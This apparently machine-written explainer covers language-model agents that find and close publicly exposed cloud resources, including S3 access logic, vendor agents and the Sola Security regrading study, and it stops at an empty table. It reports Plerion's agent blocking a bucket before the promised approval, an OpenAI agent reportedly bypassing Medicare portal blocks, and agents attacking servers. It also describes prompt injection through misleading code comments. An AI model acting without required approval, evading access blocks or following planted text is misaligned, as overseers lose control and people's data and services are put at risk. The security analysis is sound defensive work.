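# AI agents that find and close publicly exposed cloud resources, and the human approval they need

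## What does a cloud remediation agent do?

A cloud remediation agent is software, built on a language model, that investigates parts of a company's cloud account that anyone on the internet can reach, then closes them or proposes a fix. Companies rent storage, databases and computing power from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Each rented item is called a resource, and its settings determine who may use it. A single wrong setting can expose customer records to anyone on the internet. The main argument for using software to fix these settings is speed, since an attacker may find the opening before an employee does.

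An exposure is any cloud resource that anyone on the internet can reach or read, whether or not somebody intended that. A shop's product photos are an exposure, and so is a folder of customer invoices that someone left open by accident. A large part of the agent's job is telling intended exposures from accidental ones, and their settings often look the same.

### How a resource becomes public

The standard example of an exposed resource is a bucket, a container for files in Amazon's S3 storage service. New buckets are private, but a user can make one public by changing its permissions, usually through a bucket policy (a short document listing who may do what) or an access control list (a set of grants on the bucket or on a single file). AWS's *How to Use Bucket Policies and Apply Defense-in-Depth* gives an everyday example in which someone uploads a file with public read permission so that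 one colleague can fetch it, which also lets everyone else fetch it without logging in.

S3's Block Public Access feature can override these permissions. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* explains that the feature has four settings, which a company can apply to one bucket or a whole account. Two settings reject new public grants, and the other two neutralise existing ones. If the bucket and account settings differ, S3 applies the most restrictive combination.

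A policy that grants access to everyone may have no effect, so a tool that read only the policy could raise a false alarm. The tool needs to work out effective access, which means who can reach a resource once all the settings that apply to it are combined. S3 treats a policy as public unless it restricts access to fixed values, such as a named account or a reasonably narrow range of network addresses. Databases and servers add firewall rules, where 0.0.0.0/0 means "every address". For an API, an interface through which programs request data or actions from each other, the tool must also check whether callers have to prove who they are.

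Public access can also be legitimate. AWS cites static websites as a normal reason for it, and its Access Analyzer tool lets an owner archive a warning to record that a bucket should stay public.

### Code, live state and drift

People can change settings by hand, in the provider's web console or from a command line. Many companies prefer infrastructure as code, in which text files declare what cloud resources should exist and with what settings. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is one common tool for this. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* describes a workflow in which an engineer edits the files, runs a "plan" that previews the changes, and then runs an "apply" that makes them.

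Because the files are text, engineers can keep them in version control and edit them through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to code that others can inspect before someone merges it into the main copy. A merged pull request often serves as a change approval, which is a recorded decision by an authorised person to allow a specific change. However, a reviewer who approved two hundred lines may have missed the one that made a database public.

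The live state is the configuration currently running in the cloud account, and drift is any difference between it and the code. In an example from HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift*, Terraform creates a server with a firewall group. Someone then uses the command line to replace that group with a newly created one that opens port 8080 to every address. Terraform's next check shows that one group identifier has replaced another, but it does not show the open port, because Terraform never managed the new group.

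An ordinary apply at that point would try to revert the manual change. The tutorial instead adds the new group to the code, making the opening part of the intended configuration. Its original code already opened port 22, used for remote login, to every address. Agreement between code and live state is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the code itself can be wrong.

### A company with three open resources

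Suppose a retailer has three resources open to the internet: a bucket of customer invoices, an API and a bucket of images for its website.

| Resource | How it became public | Does the live state match the code? | Sensible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices bucket | An employee opened it by hand in the console | No, the code declares it private | Close it in the live state; the code is already right |
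| API | A merged code change published it without authentication | Yes | Correct the code and deploy it |
| Website-images bucket | The company opened it on purpose | Yes | Leave it open and keep a record of why |

A drift check would flag only the invoices bucket, while a scan for anything public would flag all three, including the one that should stay public.

### What fixed rules do

Automated fixes for public exposure are older than language-model agents. Rule-based remediation applies a fixed action whenever a fixed condition holds, without using a model. A standard example is AWS Config, a service that records resource settings and checks them against rules. AWS (2019) added remediation actions to it in March of that year and used a public bucket as the example in the announcement. By September, AWS (2019) had let the actions run without manual intervention. Each action is a prewritten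 script, and AWS supplies one for public buckets that turns on Block Public Access to disable public reading and writing.

Cloud Custodian, an open-source rule engine, works in much the same way. One policy in its *S3* examples runs whenever someone creates a bucket or changes the bucket's policy, and adds a statement that stops everyone except some AWS logging services from making files public.

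Cloudflare, a network and security company, brought the approach to shared documents in August 2026. Its *Automatically remediate Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace findings* describes policies in which an administrator chooses a type of finding once, and Cloudflare then revokes the external sharing "without human intervention". The automatic fix covers files in those two office suites, not buckets or databases. A few months earlier, the same kind of repair needed a click, as Dunbrack and Leslie describe in *See risk, fix risk*. That earlier version removes the risky sharing but doesn't change the file or its ownership, so a mistaken click does fairly little damage.

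At the retailer, an automatic rule against public buckets would correctly close the invoices bucket without any analysis. It would also close the images bucket, and the pictures would disappear from the website. AWS allows exceptions for individual resources, but somebody has to enter them before the rule runs. The API would stay open because the rule only covers buckets.

A fixed rule can also act on outdated data. AWS warns that automatic remediation in AWS Config relies on periodic snapshots of compliance, so it can start on a resource that someone has already fixed. Still, the same recorded condition always leads to the same action, and an engineer can tell from reading the rule what it will do.

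### The agent's cycle

An agent uses a language model in this process. The model receives a finding as text, requests a query or a command, reads the result, and continues until it has enough information to write a conclusion or a change. The full cycle has the steps below, though products merge or skip some of them.

A cloud remediation agent first lists the resources in every account and region, including those that nobody declared in code. Next, a scanner flags every bucket, port or API that looks public. Fixed rules can do this detection well enough.

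The model is most useful during investigation. For the invoices bucket, the agent would determine who can actually access it, what kind of data it holds, and whether any applications read from it, then trace the exposure to a manual change by a particular employee. Configuration files can't answer all of these questions. *Neo Security*, which introduces an agent from Pulumi, another maker of infrastructure-as-code tools, describes querying the cloud provider directly, for instance by simulating whether a given identity could perform a given action.

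The agent then checks whether an authorised person allowed the resource to be public. The evidence might be a pull request, a ticket or an archived warning. In the retailer's case, the invoices bucket has no such record. The API has a merged pull request, which may or may not show that someone decided to publish it without authentication.

If the exposure should be closed, the agent can take two kinds of action. Containment closes it immediately but temporarily, by changing the live environment directly. A corrective change is a lasting fix, made in the infrastructure as code and then deployed.

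Containing an exposed bucket usually means switching on Block Public Access. The faulty policy stays in place, and AWS notes that removing the block makes the bucket public again. The block can also cut off legitimate users. In an example from the same documentation, one policy grants access to a logging service, a second company account and the public. Turning on the setting that restricts public buckets cuts off the second account as well as the public, because a single public statement makes the whole policy count as public. An action's blast radius is everything that could stop working or be damaged if the action is wrong, and here it includes a business partner.

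Containment also creates drift. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* lists changes by "other automation tools" among the causes of drift, and a remediation agent is such a tool. If the agent added authentication to the retailer's API only in the live state, the next apply could remove it, because the code still declares an API without authentication. So for the API, the agent has to edit the code and open a pull request. The request waits at an approval gate, a point where an action cannot proceed until a person, or a rule that a person set, allows it.

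A merged fix closes the exposed resource only once it is deployed to the cloud account. Companies often automate this step too. For example, AWS has published a workflow in which one agent investigates a fault, a second applies the fix to the code and creates a pull request for human review, and a pipeline then deploys it.

The last step is the retest. GitHub's code-scanning agent, described in *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), reruns the original analysis before it opens a pull request. A cloud agent can check its edited files the same way, but it can't confirm that the resource is closed until the change is deployed. It should then also test that legitimate use still works, because a retest that checked only for public access would count closing the website-images bucket as a success.

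### What the language model adds, and what it costs

An agent's clearest advantage over fixed rules is that it can take context into account. Help Net Security's *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (2026) reports that each of 599 vendor rules assigned the same severity in every environment, while an agent that examined the environment changed the severity of 75.1% of the findings it checked. A model can also edit code it has never seen before, whereas a fixed script handles only the cases its author anticipated. It can also explain a change to the person who must approve it, which is very useful when that person did not build the resource.

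One drawback is that the same finding can lead to different wording, a different edit or even a different verdict on a second run. To limit this variation, Plerion, a cloud security company whose agent appears below, lets customers attach scripts to the agent's skills so that fixed code calculates any figures instead of the model guessing them.

The other drawback is that misleading text can sway the agent. Pulumi counts code comments and the history of commits and reviews among its agent's evidence of intent. This is sensible, as intent is often written nowhere else, but it means the model's input includes text written by other people. A comment beside the invoices bucket claiming that the security team had approved public access could change the verdict even if no one had approved anything. A fixed rule that tests one setting avoids this problem because it doesn't use comments. ITPro's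 *'The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes'* lists prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows text as an instruction when it should treat it as data, among the risks that AI agents bring.

Some designs combine the two approaches. *Auto-remediate insecure cloud resources with AI*, a guide from Port, which makes portals for software developers, describes a fixed rule that checks each new database for three faults, including public access. If the rule finds any, it starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a prewritten instruction to correct all three in Terraform and open a pull request, which a person reviews and merges. The trigger is predictable, and the model only proposes changes. But the rule runs when a database first appears in Port's catalogue, so it would miss one that somebody made public a month later, and the workflow has no step that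 checks for an approval.

### Three current products

The capabilities in this part are vendor claims, taken from the makers' own descriptions.

Wiz is a cloud security company owned by Google. According to its *Introducing the Green Agent*, the company's remediation agent traces a finding across cloud resources, permissions, network paths and code to a root cause, and identifies the person who should fix it. It then gives a verdict, "Remediate" or "Ignore", with a confidence score. It also provides commands or Terraform edits, which a user can turn into a pull request with one click. The agent marks steps that could affect availability as suggested or optional and adds instructions for restoring the service. It also considers how a team handled similar findings before, so a habit of ignoring some type of warning will affect later advice, which helps if the habit was sound. Wiz released the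 agent as a public preview and gave no error rate for the confidence score.

The Green Agent at first gave only advice, but Wiz has since connected it to live systems. In a playbook written after July 2026, Wiz describes prebuilt actions that customers install in their own cloud and run with one click, and workflows with varying human involvement. In a "human-in-the-loop" workflow, a developer reviews the agent's analysis before the system removes excessive permissions from a server. The "AI-led" example is limited to low-severity findings in internal tools and ends in a pull request. Wiz's announcement of the workflow feature gives an example with less human involvement, in which a high-confidence verdict automatically triggers an action such as blocking public access to a bucket, and the security team receives a summary.

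Pulumi's Neo Security is more cautious about making changes. Its assessment is read-only, and it puts proposed fixes into pull requests, leaving deployment to the customer's existing process. The assessment starts by building a threat model of the customer's accounts, including which data matters most and which attackers are realistic. It then maps possible attack routes and gathers evidence to prove or refute each one. Pulumi's published sample findings, anonymised from real runs, include a test cluster reachable from any address and a database snapshot shared with an outside account. The product is a research preview for a small group of invited customers.

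Plerion's agent, Pleri, works largely through chat tools such as Slack. It investigates a finding, opens a pull request, reminds people when the request goes stale, and confirms after the merge that the bucket is closed. Plerion says that around 90% of a typical backlog of findings is not exploitable, but doesn't show how it got that number. It also promises that "every change needs approval", but in its own demonstration, Pleri blocks access to a public production bucket holding personal data "as a stopgap" before anyone approves. Pleri also opens a pull request to correct the Terraform, and an employee then approves that code change.

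## How much does it matter to close an exposure quickly?

Pleri's stopgap makes sense only if a stranger is likely to find the open bucket before a colleague approves the fix. That depends on how long exposures stay open and how soon somebody finds them. Good measurements of both for the same kind of resource are scarce. Most figures come from companies that sell security products, and they tend to measure related quantities instead.

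### How soon somebody finds an exposure

AWS runs MadPot, a network of decoy servers that exist only for attackers to find. According to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), the median time between the launch of a new decoy and the first attempt to exploit AI software on it fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest contact in 2026 came after 87 seconds.

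Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) explains that these figures are for decoys that imitate AI systems, the target whose popularity with attackers is growing fastest in AWS's data. The 107 minutes is therefore probably too pessimistic for a storage bucket. An attacker can find a server by scanning internet addresses, but usually has to guess a bucket's name or come across a link to it. Also, an attempted exploit doesn't necessarily result in theft.

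### How long companies leave them open

Intruder, which sells security scanning, measured repair times among 3,000 of its customers in the year to July 2026. Help Net Security's *Weak IAM affects up to 98% of cloud environments* reports averages of 8 to 16 days at smaller organisations, 35 days at those with 1,000 to 5,000 employees, 19 days at those with 5,000 to 10,000, and 10 days at the largest. Intruder's own summary, *2026 Cloud Security Index*, suggests that mid-sized companies are slowest because their cloud accounts are as complex as a large enterprise's but fewer people look after them.

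These averages cover every kind of misconfiguration, including old access keys and missing encryption, and a team would presumably close a public bucket of invoices sooner than replace an old key. But other features of the data probably make the averages too low. Intruder's customers pay for daily checks, which most companies may not have. Andrew describes the measure as "how quickly teams fix what they find", so it seems to count time from detection, and it presumably leaves out problems that nobody ever fixed. An earlier Intruder report, on internet-facing systems, warned about repairs that take 40 to 50 days and gave exposed databases and admin panels as examples of what attackers can break into during that time.

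A rough calculation helps to compare these figures. If an undiscovered exposure is equally likely to be found at any moment, and half of all exposures of its type are found within a time m, the chance that somebody has found it by time t is 1 − 2^(−t/m).

| Median time to discovery | Found if closed after 1 hour | After 1 day | After 10 days | After 35 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 minutes (AI decoys, 2026) | 32% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
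| 19.5 hours (AI decoys, 2024) | 3% | 57% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30 days (an invented figure for an obscure bucket) | 0.1% | 2% | 21% | 55% |

Real attackers don't arrive at a constant rate, so the percentages are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that if scanners find a type of resource within a day, a company gains almost nothing by cutting its repair time from 35 days to 10. To gain much, it would have to cut that time to hours or minutes. An obscure bucket takes longer to find, so each day saved lowers the chance that an attacker finds it before it is closed.

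### Exposures that last minutes

Some exposures end before any scan detects them. Aryon, a cloud security company, calls this problem ShutterGap. Help Net Security's *ShutterGap*, which reads like Aryon's own announcement, puts the number of short-lived public AWS resources at 3,731,699 a year, or roughly 10,000 a day. They often stay public for only minutes or hours. For example, an owner can share a snapshot, a saved copy of a disk or database, with every AWS customer by changing one setting. An attacker who copies the snapshot while it is public keeps that copy after the owner makes the original private.

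The figure deserves some suspicion. The announcement gives it to the last digit but doesn't explain how Aryon counted, or whether it scaled up a shorter period to a year. The announcement first describes all 3.7 million resources as "containing highly sensitive information", but later bases the claim about private data on "a sample test" of unstated size. Aryon also has a commercial interest, since it argues that other vendors' scanning products can't detect the problem and that companies should turn to prevention.

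Older research supports the claim that publicly shared AWS resources leak secrets. *AWS CloudQuarry* (Security Café, 2024) collected 500 GB of material, including credentials, access keys and private code, from public machine images, the templates AWS uses to start servers. *Publicly Exposed AWS SSM Command Documents* (ramimac, 2024) found access keys in publicly shared documents that hold commands for servers to run. Neither confirms Aryon's count or shows how much of the leakage happens in short bursts.

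An agent that relies on periodic scans will miss most exposures that last minutes, however good its judgement is. If a scan runs every T hours and a resource is open for a shorter time d, the chance that the scan catches it is d/T. A daily scan, which Intruder runs, would catch a thirty-minute exposure about 2% of the time, while an hourly scan would catch it half the time.

To see the rest, the agent has to run whenever the provider records a change, much as the Cloud Custodian policy described earlier runs when someone edits a bucket's permissions. Even then, the model needs time to investigate, and waiting for a reviewer adds more. If someone has already copied the resource, closing it won't help much, and it is more useful to find out who read it and replace any keys it contained.

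### An AI-run campaign in September 2026

Attackers also use AI agents. On 10 September 2026, Amazon's analysts found a server running Cairn, an open-source framework that coordinates several AI agents to look for a way into a network. The server's operator had left it open to the internet without a login, so the analysts could read the operator's prompts and the agents' output.

Amazon published its report on the AWS Security Blog on 20 November. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) says the activity lasted about 48 hours from 8 September and targeted universities in East Asia. Amazon links the operator to China with moderate confidence. The operator gave the agents a list of addresses and the goal "obtain shell access", which means getting a command line on the target machine, and the agents worked out the steps themselves.

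One target was a Redis server, an in-memory database that accepted connections without a password. The agents attacked it for 16 hours and took 148 actions without success, according to Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes how they tried to load their own code through the database's replication feature, escape from its scripting sandbox and corrupt its memory. They also collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories and research papers, then spent more than six hours unsuccessfully trying over 30,000 combinations of credentials on other services.

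The agents finally got in through a medical imaging application. It had a previously unknown flaw that let an attacker use a crafted file name to place an upload outside the intended folder. The agents went from mapping the application's API to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

The attacking agents' 16 hours of failure are only partly reassuring, because they were trying to get a command line, which is harder to get than data. Anyone who can connect to a Redis server without a password can normally read what is in it. The delay did leave time for somebody to notice, though. A configuration check could have flagged the missing password, and closing the exposure in the first hour would have ended that line of attack. The imaging application is a harder case because the flaw was in its code. An agent that reads cloud settings would have seen a public web application, which the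 university may have intended.

An earlier campaign is better evidence of the harm simple exposures can do. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in through management ports open to the internet and weak passwords with no second factor. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the devices. The campaign took 38 days, about as long as Intruder's mid-sized customers take on average to make a repair, though the devices were not cloud resources.

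### The Medicare portal

An agent can also find an exposure while doing ordinary research. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent obtained files from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There are two accounts of how it did so.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent's requests and that the agent got around the blocks to reach non-public files. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", but did not say what those actions were.

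*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) gives the other account, based on archived copies of the site. The portal had required no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also enabled guest access, and a script on the site sent the statistics service's visitors to an address that needed no credentials. On this account, the agent may just have gone where the site sent it. The government also said the agent had written files to the server. Martin suggests these were chart images, which the portal generated on every request.

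Neither account is proven. The archived script that Martin links to dates from April 2025, fourteen months before the incident, and someone may have changed the portal in between. Martin also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found the same groups of agents using real attack techniques on other websites, so a deliberate bypass is plausible. Both accounts could be partly right if some addresses blocked the agent and the guest address gave it access. The agent's logs would probably settle the question, but as of 25 September neither OpenAI nor the government had released them.

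If the guest address did stay open, it had been open for about fifteen months when the agent used it. A security executive quoted by SC Media said that OpenAI took nearly two months to identify the incident and that the government heard of it only in September. The harm seems to have been small. According to a Reuters report relayed by bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, defence minister Richard Marles said that the portal held aggregate statistics and no personal medical data. A fast remediation agent would have helped only if it could also tell that the government wanted the files kept private, and the site's own code suggested the opposite.

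### Preventing exposures instead

If attackers can arrive within two hours and some exposures last only minutes, it may be better to prevent exposures than to close them afterwards. Aryon makes this argument, which is still sound even if the 3.7 million figure is wrong.

The simplest way to prevent exposures is to block public access across the whole account. If the retailer in the earlier example had done this with S3's Block Public Access, the employee who opened the invoices bucket by hand would have exposed nothing. Andrew reports that 81% of the AWS accounts in Intruder's data lacked this setting. Some of those companies may block public access on each bucket separately. Others may need a public bucket, which they can't have with the account-wide block because S3 applies the stricter of the account and bucket settings. The retailer would have to move its website images to another account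 or serve them some other way before turning on the block.

There is some evidence that safer defaults reduce exposure. In Intruder's data, 76% of AWS accounts and 64% of Azure accounts had at least one exposed service, compared with 8% on Google Cloud. Andrew attributes part of the gap to Google's more secure default settings. Differences in the services each provider offers, or in the kinds of company that choose each one, may also explain part of it.

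Organisation policies cover more than storage. AWS's version, called service control policies, limits what people and software in a company's accounts can do, and even an account's own administrator can't exceed those limits. Aryon recommends policies that forbid public sharing for each type of resource. AWS then refuses any request to share a snapshot publicly, so there is no exposure to close. But such a policy only affects new requests, so a snapshot that someone made public last year stays public. A badly drafted policy could also stop a team from sharing data with a legitimate partner.

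Companies can also check infrastructure as code before they deploy it. This check could have prevented the exposure of the retailer's API, where the fault was in the code, but it would have missed the invoices bucket, which an employee made public by hand.

Together these controls would prevent many of the exposures that a remediation agent would otherwise have to close, with less effort and more predictably, but old resources would remain. Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, tracked four business products from January 2024 to May 2026 and found that the share of servers on the oldest versions barely changed. Those servers are probably abandoned. Closing one takes some investigation, since there may be no owner to ask and something may still depend on it.

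Data can also be exposed through buckets that are allowed to be public. The website-images bucket is public for a good reason, so every preventive control has to allow it. If an employee later uploads a customer spreadsheet to it, the controls won't block the upload because no setting has changed. An agent that inspects buckets' contents could notice the spreadsheet if it keeps checking buckets that someone has already approved.

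A given block also doesn't cover every service. Palo Alto Networks' *All Paths Lead to Your Cloud* (2025) describes configuration mistakes that allow public access to other AWS services, including Lambda, which runs a customer's code on demand. S3's block has no effect on those services. New software is a problem for the same reason. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, first shipped with a control panel on 5 January 2026. Censys saw two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. A company is unlikely to have a rule for a three-month-old product, but a language model can at least read the product's documentation and try to work out whether the panel should be public.

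## Can an agent tell a dangerous exposure from a harmless one?

When a scanner labels a resource "public", it may mean only that one setting would let strangers in. Before an agent closes the resource, it needs answers to four questions:

1. Does a setting allow public access?
2. Can someone on the internet actually reach the resource?
3. Does it hold, or give access to, anything sensitive?
4. Does anything depend on its being public?

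Security Hub, an AWS service that collects security findings, treats misconfiguration, reachability and sensitive data as separate traits, according to AWS's *Supported trait types in Security Hub*. The sensitive-data trait applies only to S3 buckets, so a public database of customer records doesn't get it. The trait that comes closest to showing whether a resource should be public is criticality, meaning the resource's importance to the business. If nobody has set it, AWS infers it from the resource's name and tags. But criticality doesn't settle whether a resource should be public, because an important resource may need to stay public or may never have been meant to be.

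### How to work out effective access

For a bucket, effective access comes down to a short formula. Datadog, a monitoring company that also sells cloud security tools, publishes the logic its scanner uses, which amounts to this:

public = (P and not R) or (A and not I)

P means that the bucket policy gives everyone a risky permission, such as reading or writing. A means that the access control list does the same. R and I are the Block Public Access settings that stop existing grants from taking effect, R for policies and I for lists. Each counts as on if it is on for either the bucket or the whole account.

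Tools can still disagree about P. Datadog's criteria count a policy as public only if its grant has no conditions, whereas AWS also counts policies whose conditions are too loose, such as a range of more than about 16.8 million addresses. A policy open to half the internet's addresses would therefore be public under AWS's test but not under Datadog's published one. An agent can also misread the access control list. When the setting behind I is on, AWS's interface returns the permissions that S3 enforces, not the list as someone wrote it, so the agent could miss a public grant that the setting hides but doesn't remove.

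For complicated policies, AWS's Access Analyzer translates the text into logical statements and uses a solver to work out who could get in. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that, in the rare cases where the analysis is inconclusive, the tool reports access that may not exist. According to AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3*, findings can also take up to 30 minutes to reflect a policy change and up to six hours to reflect a change to the account-wide block on public access. An agent that turned on that block and rechecked the findings immediately might conclude that its fix had failed.

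According to AWS's *Configuration for internet access*, a server is reachable from the internet only if it has a route to the internet, a public address, and firewall rules that admit the traffic. One set of rules covers the server and another covers its part of the network, and both must admit the traffic.

A server without a public address can also be exposed through a load balancer, which accepts requests and forwards them. Datadog tests for this by checking that the balancer's firewall allows traffic on some port, that the balancer accepts requests on that port and forwards them to a port on the server, and that the server's firewall allows them there.

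An attacker can use an open port only if a program is listening on it, and network settings don't show whether one is. AWS has added a scanner to Security Hub that checks by connecting from the internet. The scanner also identifies the service behind each open port, according to the announcement reproduced in thenote.app's *AWS Security Hub now offers Network Scanning to identify publicly reachable resources*.

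An API often has a gateway that receives requests, an authentication check, and a function that processes the requests. Datadog treats a Lambda function as public if its own policy lets anyone call it. That test can miss an open API, because the policy may allow calls only from the gateway while the gateway accepts requests from everyone. Even if the gateway requires no authentication, the function's code may check each caller, which no cloud setting would reveal.

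An exposed function's permissions limit what an intruder could do. Classmethod's *AWS Security Hubの「露出」検出結果で潜在リスクを可視化してみた* shows a Security Hub finding from July 2026 about a function that anyone could invoke. According to the finding, the function had "limited effective permissions", which reduced the potential damage.

### Testing access from outside

An agent can also skip some of this reasoning and try to connect. Dikshant and Verma (2025), in *Alert or Noise?*, did this in an AWS test account. For each bucket a scanner flagged, their system requested access without logging in and treated the alert as genuine only if the request succeeded. For servers, it checked whether a service answered on the open port.

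They report that this cut false positives from 2,940 to 180 across 3,500 alerts, though a third of the remaining alerts were still false. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. The test account had 50 buckets, 40 servers and 30 users, which seems too few for 3,500 distinct alerts. Subtracting the 2,940 false positives from the 3,500 alerts leaves 560 genuine ones, but the reported detection rate of 91% implies about 395.

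A failed request from outside doesn't prove that a bucket is closed, because a bucket can block requests to list its files and still serve a file to anyone who knows the file's name.

### Sensitive contents and legitimate users

A successful request shows that a file is readable, but the agent still has to decide whether the exposure is dangerous. The simplest way is to rely on labels. *Precision over Noise* (2025), another paper by Dikshant and Verma, describes a fixed rule that combines bucket settings with a "SensitiveData" tag. In a simulation with over 1,000 buckets, more than 80% of the alerts from a commercial product's default rules were false positives. Many came from old access lists that no longer had any effect. The combined rule removed every false positive and missed no known exposure.

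That perfect score probably wouldn't hold elsewhere, because the researchers labelled the alerts themselves and tuned the rule through repeated testing. Still, it suggests that a company can write a good deal of context into a fixed rule without a language model. But a rule that relies on tags could miss the retailer's invoices bucket if the employee who opened it never tagged it. An agent that reads a sample of the files is more likely to catch the exposure, but it needs permission to read customer data.

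Finding out who depends on public access is harder. Access Analyzer doesn't help, since it checks policies, not access logs. Pulumi says its agent can use logs, metrics and network traffic, which would at least show whether strangers are downloading anything. The agent would still have to interpret that traffic, because thousands of anonymous requests might come from customers loading product photos or from someone copying invoices. A week without requests doesn't prove that nobody needs access, since a partner might collect a file only once a quarter.

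### The Sola Security study

In *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, Goldberg and Engelberg (2026) had an agent regrade 9,967 findings that two commercial security platforms had rated HIGH in eight production cloud environments. Goldberg and Engelberg work at Sola Security and were evaluating their own system. The findings included vulnerable software and other faults as well as public exposures.

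The agent starts with the vendor's description of the fault, the state of the resource, and a map of what the resource connects to. It forms a hypothesis about how an attacker would exploit the fault and revises it while gathering evidence. If the agent runs out of budget before reaching a conclusion, the vendor's grade stands.

The agent may count a fact as evidence only if it observed the fact in the data and the fact is relevant to the attack it is assessing. Encrypting stored files, for instance, doesn't make a public bucket safer, because anyone allowed to read the bucket receives the decrypted files. A query that returns nothing isn't evidence of safety, since the data may never have been collected. The agent also ignores protections that could exist only in application code, because it can't observe them.

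The agent needs more evidence to raise a grade than to lower one. It can lower a grade if it observes one property that offsets the fault. To raise a grade, it needs positive evidence that the fault is worse than usual, and it must also check for firewalls and other protections that could block access.

In the paper's main example, a firewall rule allows traffic from any address to an administrative port. The agent finds that the rule applies only to internal load balancers, so it lowers the severity from HIGH to MEDIUM, but no lower, because someone already inside the network could still get through.

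The agent lowered 58.5% of the grades and raised 16.6%, for the total of 75.1% mentioned earlier. The imbalance is partly due to the design, since lowering a grade takes less evidence than raising one and a HIGH finding can rise only one level. A simple correction to the vendors' rules wouldn't have achieved the same result, because 62 of the 138 rules produced some findings that the agent lowered and others that it raised. For 57 of those 62, both happened within a single environment. Evidence from beyond the flagged resource was decisive in 49% of the verdicts, which supports the idea that an agent has to investigate the resource's surroundings.

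Goldberg and Engelberg sorted the reasons into six patterns. The shares below cover the 4,772 re-graded findings whose deciding fact could be confirmed through a cloud provider's interface.

| What decided the verdict | Share | Usual effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The resource is attached to nothing or abandoned | 32.3% | Lower |
| The internet can't reach it | 25.4% | Lower |
| The public exposure is real | 19.4% | Higher |
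| No live service runs behind it | 12.4% | Lower |
| It admits only specific sources | 7.5% | Lower |
| An account-level block cancels the fault | 3.0% | Lower |

All six mainly concern whether a fault is real and whether an attacker could reach it. None covers whether a legitimate user needs public access, so the study provides little evidence on the fourth question.

### What the 99.4% means

Goldberg and Engelberg checked the agent's facts against live AWS accounts instead of the map that the agent had used. For example, if the agent had lowered a grade because a load balancer was internal, they queried AWS to see whether it was still internal. They confirmed 99.4% of the facts that this method could settle.

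The figure falls to 97.3% for all the findings the check could read, and to 81.8% if every unchecked finding counts as wrong. The 81.8% is a worst case, since many of the unchecked facts were presumably correct. The check covered only one of the two platforms and only five types of resource. Roughly 4,000 findings concerned just 531 resources, so there were fewer independent cases than the number of findings suggests. The facts matched for 528 of those resources.

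The agent can report a correct fact and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose it reports that a server sits behind an internal load balancer, but misses a second balancer that faces the internet. The check would confirm what the agent reported, but the server would still be exposed. The researchers didn't measure how often the agent missed a fact that would have changed its verdict. They also didn't test whether the new grades were right, or whether attackers were more likely to exploit the findings the agent had raised.

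The researchers also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort the agent's explanations into the six patterns twice. The two runs agreed 91.2% of the time, so the explanations were easy to classify. But the researchers ran the agent itself only once, so its consistency is unknown.

Goldberg and Engelberg argue that checking each finding against its environment is a precondition for acting without human approval, but they say they did not measure any actions. An agent that closes a resource by mistake can take down a website, while a mistaken downgrade leaves an exposure lower in somebody's queue.

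### Why a small error rate can cause many wrong closures

Suppose a company has 1,000 public resources, of which 960 are public on purpose and 40 by accident. An agent judges each resource, is right 95% of the time for both kinds, and closes those it judges accidental. It closes 38 of the 40 accidental exposures but also 48 of the 960 intended ones, so more than half of its closures are mistakes. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on this task, because an agent that never closed anything would be right 96% of the time.

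In general, if p is the share of exposures that are accidental, s the share of those that the agent closes, and f the share of intended exposures that it closes by mistake, then:

share of closures that are wrong = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + ps)

The table keeps s at 95% and varies the other two. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Accidental exposures in 1,000 | Intended ones closed by mistake | Wrong closures | Right closures | Share of closures that are wrong |
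|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 48 | 38 | 56% |
| 40 | 1% | about 10 | 38 | 20% |
| 40 | 0.1% | about 1 | 38 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 5% | 30 | 380 | 7% |

Sola's 0.6% disagreement rate measures incorrect facts. An agent can get every fact right and still close something the company needs, so the rate is unsuitable for f, where it would give about six wrong closures.

Repeated scans could make wrongful closures more likely. If an agent had an independent 1% chance each day of misjudging a resource that was meant to be public, it would wrongly close about 26% of such resources at least once within 30 days. Sola's agent reduces this risk by reusing its earlier verdict when nothing about a finding has changed, but this means it also repeats any earlier mistake.

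A company might still accept many wrong closures if leaks cost it far more than outages. In the first row of the table, the agent makes 48 wrong closures for every 38 right ones, so closing everything it flags saves money on average if a leak costs more than about 1.3 times as much as an outage. But the cost of a wrong closure varies widely. Blocking an unused image folder costs almost nothing, while blocking the files a checkout page needs could stop all sales.

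The last row shows that the same agent also makes far fewer mistakes if the company first excludes the resources it knows should be public, because accidental exposures then make up more of what remains. AWS similarly advises companies to identify the accounts that need public buckets before imposing an organisation-wide block.

### The retailer's three resources

The four questions give these answers for the retailer, assuming that no other control stands in the way:

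| Question | Invoices bucket | API | Website-images bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
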